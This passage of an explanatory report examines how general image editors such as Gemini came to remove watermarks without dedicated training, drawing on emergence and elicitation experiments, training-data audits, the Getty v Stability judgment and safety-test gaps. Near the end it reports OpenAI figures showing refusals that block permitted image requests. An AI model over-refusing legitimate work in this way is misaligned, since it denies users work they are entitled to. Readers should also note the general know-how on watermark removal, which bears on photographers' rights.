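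The wording that scored highest on automatic measures of visual quality also scored lowest on closeness to the original. People who compared the results by eye consistently preferred Nano Banana 2 to specialist restoration networks, even though it sometimes exaggerated details or made them inconsistent. A user who has only the watermarked preview is in a similar position because they can't compare the result with the original.

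A low fidelity score is therefore little comfort to a stock photographer, whose customers often need only a convincing picture.

### Why see-through marks can still be hard

The formula suggests that faint marks should be easy to remove, because most of the original image is still in the file. But Android Authority and Sherrer reported that Gemini 2.0 Flash struggled with semi-transparent marks. Leng and colleagues' results help explain how the formula and these reports could both be right.

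They compared five networks on marks of different strengths. WDNet, SplitNet and SLBR were existing watermark removers, which they retrained on their own pictures. LaMa, the inpainting network, was again given the true outline. In RIRCI, their own design, one part recovers what shows through the mark, another fills the area from its surroundings, and a final step merges the two. The scores are PSNR in decibels.

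| Network | 10–40% opacity | 40–70% opacity | 70–100% opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| WDNet | 29.04 | 34.55 | 35.29 |
| SplitNet | 35.97 | 40.20 | 40.99 |
| SLBR | 38.02 | 40.50 | 40.40 |
| LaMa | 33.38 | 32.85 | 31.56 |
| RIRCI | 43.21 | 42.47 | 41.38 |

RIRCI did best on the faintest marks, which fits the theory. Its score falls by 1.8 dB from the faintest group to the strongest, but LaMa's falls by the same amount, and opacity should make no difference to LaMa because it discards everything under the mark before it starts. The pictures or marks in the groups probably differed in difficulty, so RIRCI's results don't show that faint marks are easier to remove.

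All three older networks did worst on the faintest marks, although LaMa's scores suggest that these pictures were, if anything, the easiest to repair. RIRCI beat SLBR by 5.2 dB on faint marks but by only 1.0 dB on strong ones. Faintly marked pictures evidently contained extra information that the older networks failed to use. Leng and colleagues noticed that those networks left remnants of the watermark, which they attributed to varying transparency. A faint mark is harder to locate, and a small error in estimating its opacity leaves a visible trace.

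A general-purpose model can also repaint the marked area as if it were a hole, without using the picture detail that shows through the mark. *Blind Visual Motif Removal from a Single Image* (2019) identified this as the drawback of using inpainting on see-through marks. Repainting works well for a small logo in a corner, but less well for a translucent name across the whole photograph.

Removing reflections in glass is a similar task to removing watermarks, because a reflection is also a faint second picture lying over the first. When Zuo and colleagues asked Nano Banana Pro to remove reflections, it scored 20.98 dB on one standard collection of 454 pictures, against 28.99 dB for WindowSeat, the best specialist system. Its squared error was more than six times as large, and the 3 dB lost by guessing sharply is too small to explain that. Part of the gap may come from the test. The model returned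 pictures at its own resolution, so the researchers had to resize them before comparing, and any slight misalignment would have lowered the score.

WindowSeat is itself a generative system, and a version built on a Qwen image-editing model scored 28.84 dB. This suggests that editing models can separate see-through layers accurately if trained to do so. Without that training, a general-purpose model may produce a good-looking picture but separate the layers poorly.

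So the reports about Gemini are consistent with the formula if the model was repainting instead of inverting the overlay. The direct way to check this would be to test a general-purpose model on watermarks of different opacity, which none of the experiments described here did.

### How far the argument goes

The argument makes it likely that a sufficiently good image editor will be able to remove watermarks, whether or not anyone wanted it to. It doesn't show when this will happen, or how well a model must recognise marks or fill holes before the result is convincing. The formula was just as true of the image models of 2022 as of Gemini 2.0 Flash. A model with the three skills might also not use them together, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

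Some of what an editing model learns also works against removal. Users want it to leave alone whatever they didn't mention, and a watermark is part of the picture they uploaded. When Zuo and colleagues asked Nano Banana Pro to sharpen a photograph with a slightly blurred background, it sharpened only the foreground. The researchers think it took the blur for a deliberate photographic effect. A model asked to "clean up" a preview could likewise treat the agency's name as deliberate and keep it, but a request to "remove the watermark" leaves no such ambiguity.

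It is also easier to see in hindsight that these skills combine to make watermark removal possible. By early 2025, researchers had published work on inpainting, finding watermarks and following editing instructions, so a developer that thought about watermarks had good reason to test whether its model could remove them. But the same reasoning predicts many other abilities, including some that models at the time turned out to lack, so a developer could accept it and still not think to test for watermark removal.

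Removing a date stamp from a photograph requires the same repainting as removing a photo agency's name. By this argument, suppressing watermark removal by weakening that repainting will also make the model worse at removing date stamps.

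## Experiments on how untrained abilities appear

Outsiders can't inspect a commercial model's training data, which makes it hard for them to study whether a model with all the skills for watermark removal will combine them. Some researchers have instead trained small models on pictures they drew themselves, deliberately leaving out certain combinations. If a model then draws one of the missing combinations, it can't have copied it from an example. Other researchers have tested copies of a large model saved at different points in its training, or have given finished models tasks they apparently weren't specifically trained to do.

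### Small blue triangles

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, trained small diffusion models on drawings of circles and triangles. Each shape was large or small and red or blue, giving eight possible combinations. The training set contained 5,000 pictures showing only four of these combinations: large red circles, large red triangles, small red circles and large blue circles. Each prompt was three digits, one for each property, because with written prompts a failure might come only from misinterpreted wording.

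Three of the four missing combinations differ from at least one training picture in only one property. For example, a large blue triangle differs from a large red triangle only in colour. The fourth, a small blue triangle, differs from every training picture in at least two properties.

During each epoch, or pass through the training data, the researchers had the model draw 50 pictures and used simple classifiers to check their shape, size and colour. The model drew roughly the right shapes and sizes by the fourth epoch, but it tended to make everything red, the most common colour in the training set, until about the tenth. At around the 20th epoch, it began to draw combinations that were missing from the training data but only one change away from those in it. Small blue triangles appeared quite suddenly at around the 40th epoch.

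Okawa and colleagues explain the jump by multiplication. The model draws a small blue triangle correctly only if it gets the shape, size and colour right, so its success rate is roughly the product of three rates. If it gets shape and size right 95% of the time but colour only 10% of the time, the product is 9%. Raising the rate for colour to 95% lifts the product to 86%. In the experiment, the model learned colour last, so colour limited its overall success rate.

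They also give a simple formula for how long a combination takes. Suppose a model has the same chance, p, of picking up each basic skill in any step of training, and never forgets one. The chance that it has all n skills after t steps is then:

P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

If p is 5%, the chance of having a given one of the three skills that watermark removal needs is 23% after five steps, but the chance of having all three is only 1%. After 40 steps, the chances are 87% and 66%. Someone who tested only for watermark removal would see almost no progress for a while and then rapid progress.

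Each extra skill also adds less delay than the one before. At the same p, a model needs 45 steps for a 90% chance of having one skill, 66 steps for all three and 79 for all six. A model that keeps training may therefore acquire many combinations quickly. Ten basic skills form 120 groups of three, and a developer reasoning from the skills alone would have to notice the one group that removes watermarks.

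The formula assumes that the model learns each skill independently. This is doubtful for image editors, since a model that recognises objects better will probably be better at finding a watermark and at guessing what lies under it.

A model doesn't always combine what it has learned. In another experiment, the only small shapes in the training data were triangles, and when the researchers asked for small circles, the model drew small triangles. They tried to correct this by training it further on one of the missing combinations, but it either still failed or forgot things it had already learned, depending on which combination they added. An image editor might develop a similar gap if its training data showed text being removed only from, say, street signs.

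Okawa and colleagues also varied the number of examples, from none to 300. The model quickly learned to change colour once the training data included about ten large blue circles. It did not learn to change shape when the number of examples was below a certain threshold. Ten pictures are easy to overlook in a large training set, so an ability that seems zero-shot may have been learned from a few examples. Nobody knows how many examples a commercial model would need.

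The researchers repeated the main experiment with photographs of celebrities' faces, varying gender, hair colour and whether the person was smiling. The model again tended to learn combinations close to its training data first, although one combination absent from that data appeared earlier than those included in it. Okawa and colleagues compare their small models to the mice and fruit flies used in biology. Studying these animals can suggest how the human brain works, but the results don't transfer directly to people.

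### Abilities that ordinary prompts do not bring out

A model may be able to draw something for some time before ordinary instructions get it to. Park, Okawa and colleagues showed this in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024), using even simpler pictures. They trained diffusion models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. In some of the five training runs, the model drew small blue circles almost perfectly from ordinary instructions after about 8,000 steps, while in others it still failed.

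The researchers then tried two other methods on saved copies of the models. In one, they exaggerated the colour in the instruction, asking for a stronger blue than usual. In the other, they directly strengthened the component of the model's internal signals that corresponds to blue. Both methods worked consistently from about 6,000 training steps, about 2,000 steps before ordinary instructions did.

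Neither method worked before about 6,000 steps, which suggests that the model first had to learn to vary colour and size separately, and that the methods did not simply force more blue into the picture. In another test, the researchers took the instruction-reading part of a fully trained model and put it into copies saved earlier in training. These copies drew small blue circles from about the same point in training as the other two methods had started to work. They had already learned to draw the circles, and lacked only a reliable connection between the instruction and the drawing.

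Researchers call this elicitation, which means finding the prompt or method that makes a model show an ability it has. Sometimes ordinary prompts never succeed. Park and colleagues trained a model on photographs of faces that included no women wearing hats, and ordinary prompts failed to produce any, even after two million training steps. The researchers did get such pictures by adjusting the model's internal signals, and the accuracy of this method rose at around 500,000 steps.

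Incomplete captions widened the gap between having an ability and showing it in response to ordinary instructions. People usually write "strawberry" without "red", and Park and colleagues show a leading image generator producing a red strawberry when the prompt asked for a yellow one. To imitate such captions, they removed the word for "red" from half of the captions on red triangles, then asked for blue triangles. Ordinary instructions failed in three of five runs even after 2,000 steps, while exaggerated instructions reached 100% accuracy after about 1,000.

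Captions on stock photographs probably have the same defect. A caption might describe a woman at a laptop without mentioning the agency's name printed across the image. If the result carries over to large models, a model could learn to separate watermarks from scenes and still respond unreliably to the words "remove the watermark". This might explain why Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in only one of Xataka On's two attempts, though chance would explain it just as well. A failed attempt is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, which is also a problem for safety tests.

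### How much training each skill needed in BAGEL

Experiments with circles do not show whether a model of realistic size also learns simple skills first. In *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining*, Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) followed the training of BAGEL, a ByteDance model that both interprets and produces pictures. BAGEL has 14 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and uses seven billion of them at a time. The team tested copies of the model saved during training and recorded how many tokens of training each skill needed to reach 85% of its best score. Tokens are the small pieces of text or picture that a model processes.

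Understanding pictures took 0.18 trillion tokens, generating them from a description took 0.68 trillion, and ordinary editing, which changes part of a picture, took 2.64 trillion. Deng and colleagues point out that editing requires both understanding and generation. Harder editing, in which the model has to work out what the new picture should contain, took 3.61 trillion. For example, one of BAGEL's showcase edits was to surround a statue with the national flower of the country that invented sushi.

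Until it had been trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens, BAGEL tended to return the picture almost unchanged when given the harder requests. After that, it began to produce sensible edits.

Watermark removal resembles ordinary editing in that erasing a logo changes only part of the picture, but it also resembles harder editing in that telling the logo from other lettering may take some reasoning. When the team cut off the input from BAGEL's picture-recognition component, scores for ordinary editing hardly changed, but scores for harder editing fell by 16%. Removing a plain logo from a corner may therefore take much less training than removing an agency's name that runs across a street full of shop signs.

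BAGEL's developers included several public collections of edits in its training data, so its editing was not an untrained ability. Deng and colleagues call an ability "emerging" if it is absent early in training and present later, a definition that also covers skills a model learns from many examples. Their results therefore show the order in which BAGEL learned its skills, but not whether it would have learned to edit without examples of edits.

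The training data also changed between the two longest stages. The team raised the image resolution and increased the share of interleaved data, which mixes several images with text and includes the editing datasets, from 25% to 45%. Scores for harder editing rose from 15 to 45 in the later part of training, and the new mix may have contributed to this along with the larger number of tokens.

BAGEL's training data probably contained some watermarks. The team cropped logos and text out of the video frames, but the filters they list for web pages don't include this step.

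Within months of the first reports of Gemini removing watermarks, ByteDance released BAGEL, an open model that edited images about as well as Gemini 2.0. On a standard English-language test of ordinary editing, judged by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, BAGEL scored 6.52 and Gemini 2.0 scored 6.32.

### Whether the jumps are real

The dispute over sudden gains is best known from language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) described abilities that were absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, and that could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer et al., 2023) argued that many such jumps result from how researchers score the tests. If a test gives credit only for a completely correct answer, steady improvement on parts of the task can look like a sudden jump.

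Suppose a model erases each of the 12 letters in a "Shutterstock" watermark cleanly 70% of the time, independently of the others. It will clean the whole name in only 1.4% of pictures. At 90% per letter, the figure is 28%, and at 99% it is 89%. A tester who counts only clean pictures will therefore report a sudden new ability, even though counting erased letters would show gradual improvement in the same model.

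Okawa and colleagues show this effect in their own data. They scored the small blue triangles from a single training run in two ways. The ability appeared suddenly when they multiplied the scores for shape, size and colour, but seemed to grow smoothly when they added them. They consider the smooth curve misleading, because a model that draws small red triangles gets two of the three properties right but still can't produce the requested picture.

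Deng and colleagues accept that their measures could create a false impression of emergence, but they think this is unlikely. They also looked at images from successive BAGEL checkpoints and saw the same change from near-copies of the input to sensible edits.

Park and colleagues found that exaggerated instructions worked about 2,000 steps earlier than ordinary ones. The choice of measure can't easily explain this gap, because they used the same classifiers for both. They also make the stronger claim that the model acquires the ability itself in a sudden transition, but their evidence for this comes mostly from very simple pictures.

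The all-or-nothing measure is usually the right one for photographers, because a preview with half of the agency's name still on it is no more useful to a customer than one with the whole name. The ability to remove watermarks can therefore become a commercial problem quite suddenly, even if the underlying skills have improved slowly.

The dispute matters more for what developers could have foreseen. If progress was gradual, a developer could have anticipated the problem by measuring how much of a watermark each version of its model left behind. If the ability arrived in a jump, tests on earlier versions would have shown little. Published evidence can't settle this for Gemini, because nobody has reported such measurements for successive versions.

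### Zero-shot tests of finished models

Finished models are easier to study, since anyone with access can send one a picture and an instruction. In the broadest test of this kind, *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested Veo 3, which Google built to generate video, on 62 tasks with 12 attempts at each. They gave the model a picture as the first frame, along with a written instruction, and judged whether the resulting video carried out the instruction. The table shows the tasks most relevant to repairing and editing pictures.

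| Task | Success rate over 12 attempts |
|---|---|
| Filling gaps in a picture (inpainting) | 100% |
| Removing noise | 100% |
| Sharpening a blurred picture | 100% |
| Brightening a dark picture | 92% |
| Replacing the background with white | 83% |
| Increasing resolution | 75% |
| Taking objects out of a scene one by one | 50% |
| Marking out separate objects in flat colours | 33% |
| Changing what lettering is made of | 33% |
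| Adding colour | 8% |

The inpainting task is the closest to watermark removal. The instruction was for white triangles to shrink and disappear, and Veo 3 had to fill in the areas they had covered. Removing a solid white logo would be much the same problem, although in this task the instruction also specified what to look for.

These rates are rough. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 attempts about once in every 20 tests, and one with a true success rate of 5% would fail all 12 more often than not. The attempts at a task also generally used the same example, so they reveal little about how the model would do on other pictures.

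Veo 3's successes would have been hard to predict. It sharpened a blurred picture every time but added colour in only one of 12 attempts, although both tasks require the model to supply plausible detail missing from the picture.

Wiedemer and colleagues write that removing noise is the only classic computer-vision task they tried that video models are explicitly trained to do. But like Zuo and colleagues, they call a test zero-shot if the model had no extra training for it, so the original training data may still have contained examples. For instance, a before-and-after video of someone restoring an old photograph could teach several of the skills in the table.

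Some of Veo's results may also be due to another model. Google's service uses a language model to rewrite instructions before they reach Veo, and the researchers treated the two as one system. For example, they suspect that the language model solved the Sudoku puzzles. But they found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve several of the main reasoning tasks from the picture alone.

When Veo 3 had to complete symmetrical patterns, the best prompt wording scored 40 percentage points higher than the worst on recognisable shapes and 64 points higher on random patterns. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore regard their figures as a lower limit on what the model can do. Their results agree with those of Park and colleagues on this point, even though Veo 3 is a commercial model and the circles were a laboratory exercise.

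A new version could also be much better than the last. Given ten attempts at each small maze, Veo 2 solved 14% of them and Veo 3 solved 78%. Google released the two models within about six months of each other. A developer that relied on tests of its previous model could badly underestimate the next one.

Zuo and colleagues ran similar tests on the image-editing model Nano Banana Pro. They used one fixed, simple instruction for each restoration task and did not pick the best of several results, so they call their figures conservative. Their results on haze show that such a model can produce appealing images that misrepresent the scene. On one of two sets of hazy photographs, it left more haze than six of the seven specialist networks, according to an automatic measure, but its score for visual appeal was within 0.02 points of the best. It also painted vivid blue skies into overcast scenes.

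*An Empirical Study of GPT-4o Image Generation Capabilities* (2025) compares GPT-4o with other models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model in the first watermark reports. In most restoration tasks GPT-4o produced better-looking pictures than Gemini, but it often changed background colours and the shapes of objects. The researchers judged InstructIR, a dedicated restoration model, to be the most accurate and balanced. Xataka On had noticed Gemini altering faces and jewellery, so unwanted changes of this kind seem to have been a common weakness of general-purpose models at the time.

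Tests in 2026 cover newer models. Besides the study of Nano Banana 2 by Sun and colleagues, *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (2026) compares about 20 editors, including GPT-Image-2, Qwen-Image-3.0 and Nano Banana 2. It tests edits that require reasoning, so a high score does not necessarily mean that a model can repair the area under a logo.

### No published count of watermark removals

No known test gives a general-purpose editor a fixed set of visibly watermarked photographs and counts how many it removes the watermark from. Researchers publish programs built to remove watermarks, such as the one in *Blind Visible Watermark Removal with Morphological Dilation* (2025), but the performance of these programs is not evidence of untrained abilities. Fernandez demonstrated removal with a general-purpose tool, Adobe Firefly, but on only one picture.

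In *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing*, Lee and Cho (2026) tested eight designs for invisible watermarks. After one ordinary edit, software could still detect seven of them at least 98.6% of the time, but it detected the eighth only 63% to 80% of the time.

The argument that models can gain the ability to remove visible watermarks without dedicated training depends on an analogy with other tasks. None of these experiments shows that a model learned to remove watermarks without examples.

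Researchers could test this directly by applying the method of Okawa and colleagues to photographs. They would train an image editor on data that included watermarked pictures and many kinds of edit, but no examples of watermark removal. They would then ask saved copies of the model to remove watermarks, using several wordings. They would have to clean the data very thoroughly, because about ten pictures were enough to teach a small model to change colours.

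They would also need a separate score for damage to the rest of the photograph. When Wiedemer and colleagues tested Veo on 30 ordinary edits, three people judged whether the model had made the requested change and whether it had done so without changing anything else.

Editing researchers already treat logo removal as a routine task. *Unlocking the Potential of Image Editing via Concept Scaling and Dense Supervision* (2026) includes "Remove TV Logo", "Remove Date Stamp" and "Remove Copyright Symbol" under text removal in its long catalogue of edits. If a model were trained on examples of every edit in that catalogue, it would be hard to call watermark removal an untrained ability.

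## Training records: how far the ability was really untrained

Okawa, Park and their colleagues knew exactly what was in their small models' training data because they had chosen every picture. Developers of commercial image editors collect pictures from the web by the billion and mostly keep the details private. The public evidence comes from a few open data sets, some technical reports, and internal messages that came out in a London court case. These sources leave little doubt that the training data includes huge numbers of watermarked pictures, but it is much harder to establish whether it also includes examples of watermarks being removed.

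### How common watermarks are in web pictures

The best-documented collection is LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion web addresses of pictures, each with a caption. LAION, a German non-profit group, compiled it from a public archive of web pages, and developers trained Stable Diffusion and other early image generators on parts of it. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) explain in *LAION-5B* that each picture has a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to carry a watermark. The group left watermarked pictures in the collection so that users could decide whether to filter them out.

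The release announcement, *LAION-5B* (Beaumont, 2022), reports that 6.1% of the pictures with English captions scored above 0.8, as did 5.6% of those with captions in other languages and 4% of those whose caption language the software couldn't identify. That comes to about 320 million pictures.

LAION's detector was trained on 90,000 pictures, half of them watermarked. The group found most of the watermarked ones by typing phrases such as "cat watermark" into a search tool built on CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with words. Because this search supplied tens of thousands of examples, CLIP had evidently learned from the web what watermarks look like and what people call them. Enough text on the web apparently mentions watermarks for this to happen, even if captions on stock photographs rarely mention the agency's mark.

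The detector itself was not very good. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, checked 1,308 random pictures from LAION-5B by hand and found watermarks on 13.45% of them, more than twice Beaumont's highest figure. They also measured how well LAION's score picked out the marked pictures. Of the pictures it flagged, 34.09% had a watermark, and it caught 51.13% of all the watermarked pictures. Those percentages correspond to the following counts:

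| | Watermarked | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the score | 90 | 174 |
| Not flagged | 86 | 958 |

A developer who removed every flagged picture would lose 174 clean ones and still have 86 watermarked pictures among the remaining 1,044. The share with watermarks would fall only from 13.5% to 8.2%. These numbers depend on the flagging threshold, which was probably lower than Beaumont's because it flagged a fifth of the sample.

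Lee and colleagues found much the same in CommonPool, a newer collection of 12.8 billion pictures and captions. Of the 955 pictures they labelled by hand, 106 had watermarks. From this sample, they estimate that 9% to 13% of the whole collection is watermarked, which would be more than a billion pictures.

Four other detectors also did much worse on these web pictures than on a standard test set, with one falling from 89% accuracy to 30%. The detectors tended to mistake any lettering for a watermark. Beaumont reports that LAION gave up on making a proper test set because people disagreed about whether small transparent text at the bottom of a picture counted as a watermark.

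### Stable Diffusion's late filter

Stability AI, a British company, funded the first version of Stable Diffusion and helped develop it with researchers in Munich. That version's model card, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion*, describes its training in unusual detail. Checkpoint 1.1, the first of four saved copies, was trained for 237,000 steps on LAION pictures with English captions and 194,000 on high-resolution LAION pictures. The card lists no watermark filter for either stage. Checkpoint 1.2 continued from 1.1 for another 515,000 steps, using only pictures with an estimated watermark probability below 0.5.

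Nearly half of checkpoint 1.2's training steps came before the watermark filter. The filter also relied on LAION's watermark score, which misses many watermarks.

LAION's members also had this problem when they adapted GLIDE, OpenAI's image generator, using about 25 million LAION pictures. The adapted model put watermarks on its output. They trained it further on about a million pictures from a mixture of LAION-5B and three other collections, and judged by eye that it then produced fewer watermarks. In March 2022, three years before the posts about Gemini, Beaumont called watermarked pictures "a big problem when training generative models".

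### The imitation Getty watermarks

Getty Images sued Stability AI in London in January 2023, partly because Stable Diffusion sometimes drew Getty's watermark on new pictures. The High Court's judgment, *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), is the most detailed public account of how an image model learns to reproduce watermarks, because the judge, Joanna Smith, had expert evidence from both sides and some of Stability's internal messages.

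The two technical experts agreed that Stable Diffusion drew Getty's watermark, often distorted, because it had been trained on pictures carrying that watermark. They also thought that the mark must have appeared on many different training pictures, because repeated training on a single marked picture would have made the model memorise the whole picture instead of the mark alone.

This resembles the averaging method of Dekel and colleagues, and makes it more plausible that a generative model learns an agency's watermark as something separate from the scenes beneath it. The experts could not say how many examples this takes. An earlier study found that diffusion models memorise whole pictures after 200 to 3,000 duplicates, but the number for a watermark might be different.

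The prompt strongly affected how often the marks appeared. One user told Getty about a prompt that put the watermark of iStock, a Getty brand, on well over half of the resulting pictures. Prompts containing "vector art" tended to produce iStock's mark and those containing "news photo" tended to produce Getty's, presumably because such phrases often accompany those agencies' pictures. An ordinary request to version 2.1 for a "photo of two girls hugging" also produced a Getty watermark. However, when Stability ran 1,000 prompts from real users through four versions of the model, it got no watermarks.

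Some users tried to prevent watermarks with a negative prompt, a list of things the picture should not contain. One wrote that adding "watermark" or "text" usually worked, but others still got watermarks. When it worked, the model was leaving out the watermark on request, which is partway to removing one. But the model was making a new picture, so it did not have to find a mark on an existing photograph or keep the rest of the photograph unchanged.

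Stability's staff knew about the problem before the first release. In July 2022 an employee reported seeing something like a Getty watermark in about one of every 20 to 25 pictures of a certain type. In February 2023 a colleague wrote that a model in training still produced clearly visible watermarks, and added, "It's in half of the data so I think that's expected". The judge took this to mean that about half of the pictures in that training set had watermarks, far more than the 13% that Lee and colleagues found in LAION-5B as a whole. Stability may have been choosing large, attractive pictures, which would favour stock photographs.

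The same message mentions "watermark conditioning". The judgment does not define the term, but it normally means training the model with a label for whether each picture has a watermark, so that it can later be set to produce pictures without one. If Stability did this, it was deliberately training the model to distinguish watermarked pictures from clean ones, though not to turn one into the other.

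By March 2023 Stability staff regarded watermarks as a reason to delay the next model, SD XL, and were "dewatermarking" its training data. The judge found that this meant taking out the marked pictures rather than erasing the marks from them. Erasing the marks would have left the company with before-and-after pairs that teach removal. A test version also started putting random furniture into pictures, possibly as a side effect of this work, and an employee linked the furniture to something called the "watermark killer".

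The filtering seems to have worked. Getty's side tried 2,600 times to get a watermark from SD XL and a related model, version 1.6, and failed every time. A separate set of experiments produced one watermark from SD XL and three from version 1.6, mostly by using Getty's captions or rewordings of them as prompts. The judge inferred that the filtering had been good enough to keep watermarks out of ordinary use.

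Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Faegre Drinker's *First Major Judgment on How UK Copyright Law Applies to Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that Getty's remaining copyright claim failed because the model's weights were not an infringing copy, and that the court found only limited trade mark infringement by earlier versions of the model. The case was about models adding watermarks, so the court had no reason to ask whether Stable Diffusion could remove them.

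### How Seedream 3.0 trained around watermarks

ByteDance tried a different approach with Seedream 3.0, a text-to-image model. For the previous version, the company had discarded every picture with a watermark, overlaid text, subtitles or a mosaic pattern. This removed about 35% of the collection, according to ByteDance Seed's *Seedream 3.0 Technical Report* (2025). The figure covers all these defects, so the share with watermarks was smaller.

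For Seedream 3.0, ByteDance recovered some of these pictures in three steps:

1. It trained a detector on 15,000 hand-labelled pictures to draw a box around each defect.
2. It kept a picture if the boxes covered less than 20% of it.
3. During training, it ignored the model's errors inside the boxes.

Suppose a logo's box covers 10% of a photograph. The model trains on the whole photograph, but only its errors on the other 90% affect the weights, so training does not reward it for drawing the logo. A small logo in a corner would easily meet the 20% limit, but an agency's name repeated across the whole picture probably would not.

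The change made the usable training set 21.7% larger. The old rule had kept 65 of every 100 pictures, so if both percentages refer to the same collection, ByteDance recovered about 14 of the 35 it had discarded, or about two-fifths.

This training only removes an incentive to reproduce watermarks. Unlike the training in *Noise2Noise*, it does not teach removal, because the model never learns what was under the logo. It could still matter if a developer later turned the model into an editor, because the model would start out less prone to drawing watermarks. ByteDance did not report testing this.

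ByteDance's detector had to find watermarks, which is also the first step in removing them. But the detector is a separate program, and there is no sign that the image model learned to find watermarks from it.

### Where before-and-after pairs come from

A model that has only learned to make pictures from descriptions still has to learn how to edit them. Developers usually teach this with triplets of a picture, an instruction and the edited picture. Examples of watermark removal are most likely to be found in these triplets.

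Brooks, Holynski and Efros introduced a method that later work followed in *InstructPix2Pix* (2022). They wrote 700 examples by hand and used them to train GPT-3, a language model, to turn a picture's caption into an editing instruction and a new caption. For a photograph of a girl riding a horse, the instruction might be to have her ride a dragon. Stable Diffusion then generated a picture for each caption, using a technique that kept the two pictures alike. This produced more than 450,000 examples without anyone retouching a photograph.

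This method could produce examples of watermark removal by accident. The pictures came from an early version of Stable Diffusion, which sometimes added imitation watermarks. If a mark appeared in only the first picture of a pair, the editor would learn from an example of removal, even though the instruction didn't mention it. Pairs with the mark in both pictures would train it to keep watermarks.

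Later collections are larger and more varied, and models such as BAGEL train on them. The 2026 catalogue of edits mentioned earlier covers watermark removal even if it never uses the word "watermark", since erasing a broadcaster's logo from the corner of a frame is the same task as erasing a photographer's name.

Broad labels make such examples hard to count. Suppose a data set of a million pairs labels a tenth of its edits "object removal" without listing the objects, and one in every thousand of those removals involves a logo laid over the picture. The data set would then contain 100 such examples, ten times as many as Okawa and colleagues' small model needed to learn to change a colour. A large editor might need far more, or far fewer if it could already remove other things.

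A developer can also use edits that add something to train a model to remove things, by swapping the before and after pictures and reversing the instruction. For example, "add a caption across the sky" becomes "remove the caption across the sky".

Ordinary training data can also contain both the clean and watermarked versions of a photograph, for instance when a newspaper publishes the clean picture while the marked preview stays on Getty's site. Beaumont reports that LAION looked for duplicates by web address, which would not catch these two copies, and Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledge that the collection contains near-duplicates. But a generator normally trains on each picture separately, with no indication that one is the clean version of the other, so it can learn watermark removal from the two copies only if somebody pairs them.

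### What the large developers disclose

None of this material comes from the companies whose products users were testing in 2025. OpenAI's description of its training data rules out almost nothing. Google's 2024 technical report on Imagen 3 gave slightly more detail. Google had filtered out unsafe, violent, low-quality, duplicate and AI-generated images. Watermarked previews may or may not have counted as low quality. In December 2024, xAI wrote that it had trained Aurora, an image model for Grok, on "billions of examples from the internet", and that Aurora could edit images supplied by users.

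These descriptions do not specify which edits each company trained its model to make, or how many of those edits removed text or logos. Google's description is the most specific about filtering, but it does not cover Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Stability published less about its training over time. Its early model cards gave the data sets, the number of training steps and the watermark threshold. The High Court of Justice noted that the cards for SD XL no longer recorded how the models were trained, and one expert had to assume that the watermark filtering had improved. Most of what is known about SD XL's filtering comes from staff messages disclosed in the lawsuit.

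### Foreseeable result or side effect

The claim that watermark removal was not a training goal holds up fairly well for the main stage of training. LAION, Stability and ByteDance all treated watermarks as a defect to keep out of their models' output. A model trained to strongly favor clean pictures may well drop a watermark when it redraws a user's photograph, but this would be a side effect of the developers' wish for clean output. The claim is weaker for the editing stage. A developer that trains a model to erase logos and date stamps on request has made removal a goal, whether or not it had stock agencies' watermarks in mind.

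The claim that the training data contained no examples of watermark removal has the least support. Even the developers would struggle to check it, because their detectors probably miss many watermarks. It is also unlikely to be true of any large collection of edits that includes text removal. Still, a watermarked image is not an example of removal, so a model could have been trained on a great many of them and have learned removal from other kinds of image repair.

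People can reasonably disagree about whether developers foresaw the ability. Those who think it was foreseeable can point out that the field had dealt with watermarks for years. Researchers at Google showed in 2017 that software could remove them, LAION had published a watermark detector by 2022, and Stability had delayed a product because of watermarks by 2023. A company that knew its model had learned what watermarks look like, and was also training it to erase objects, had most of the information it needed to predict that the model would remove watermarks.

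Those who consider watermark removal a side effect can answer that staff at LAION and Stability were trying to stop models from adding watermarks nobody had asked for. In the messages quoted in the judgment, nobody at Stability raises the possibility that a user might upload a watermarked photograph and ask for a clean one. Staff could easily have thought of watermarks only as a flaw in generated images, without considering that those in uploaded images might need protection.

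On this evidence, watermark removal was foreseeable by early 2025, but it is unclear whether anyone responsible for Gemini 2.0 Flash foresaw it. Google's test plans and results from before March 2025 might show whether anyone did.

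## Published safety tests and why they can miss an ability

Google has not published its test plans for Gemini 2.0 Flash, so outsiders have to rely on the model's system card. None of the image-model cards from Google and OpenAI described below mentions removing another person's watermark. The companies may still have tested for it, because a card summarises a large testing programme in a few pages. Outside researchers have tested some of these models, but for other harms.

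### OpenAI's image models

OpenAI published its system card for GPT-4o's image generator on 25 March 2025, ten days after the first post about Gemini removing watermarks. OpenAI had worked with outside testers, called red teamers, who manually tried to make the system produce forbidden images. It then turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test, had a model write thousands more from the text of its policies, and added prompts based on everyday use.

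On each test, the company measured how often the system avoided producing anything against policy and how often it avoided refusing a permitted request. On the red teamers' conversations, the filters alone scored 95.5% on the first measure and 94.1% on the second. Adding the chat model's own refusals raised the first score to 97.1% but lowered the second to 85.6%. On the everyday prompts, the refusals changed each score by only 0.3 percentage points.

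OpenAI asked the red teamers to explore topics it had prioritized. It also warned that the model could "alter photographs in ways that could be detrimental to the people depicted". Removing a watermark harms the photographer, who usually isn't in the photograph.

At launch, OpenAI also did not allow edits to uploaded photographs of children, and its classifier recognised 97% of such pictures in a test. This rule could have misled anyone who tested for watermark removal with a school photographer's proof, because the system would usually have blocked the edit whether or not OpenAI had a rule about watermarks.

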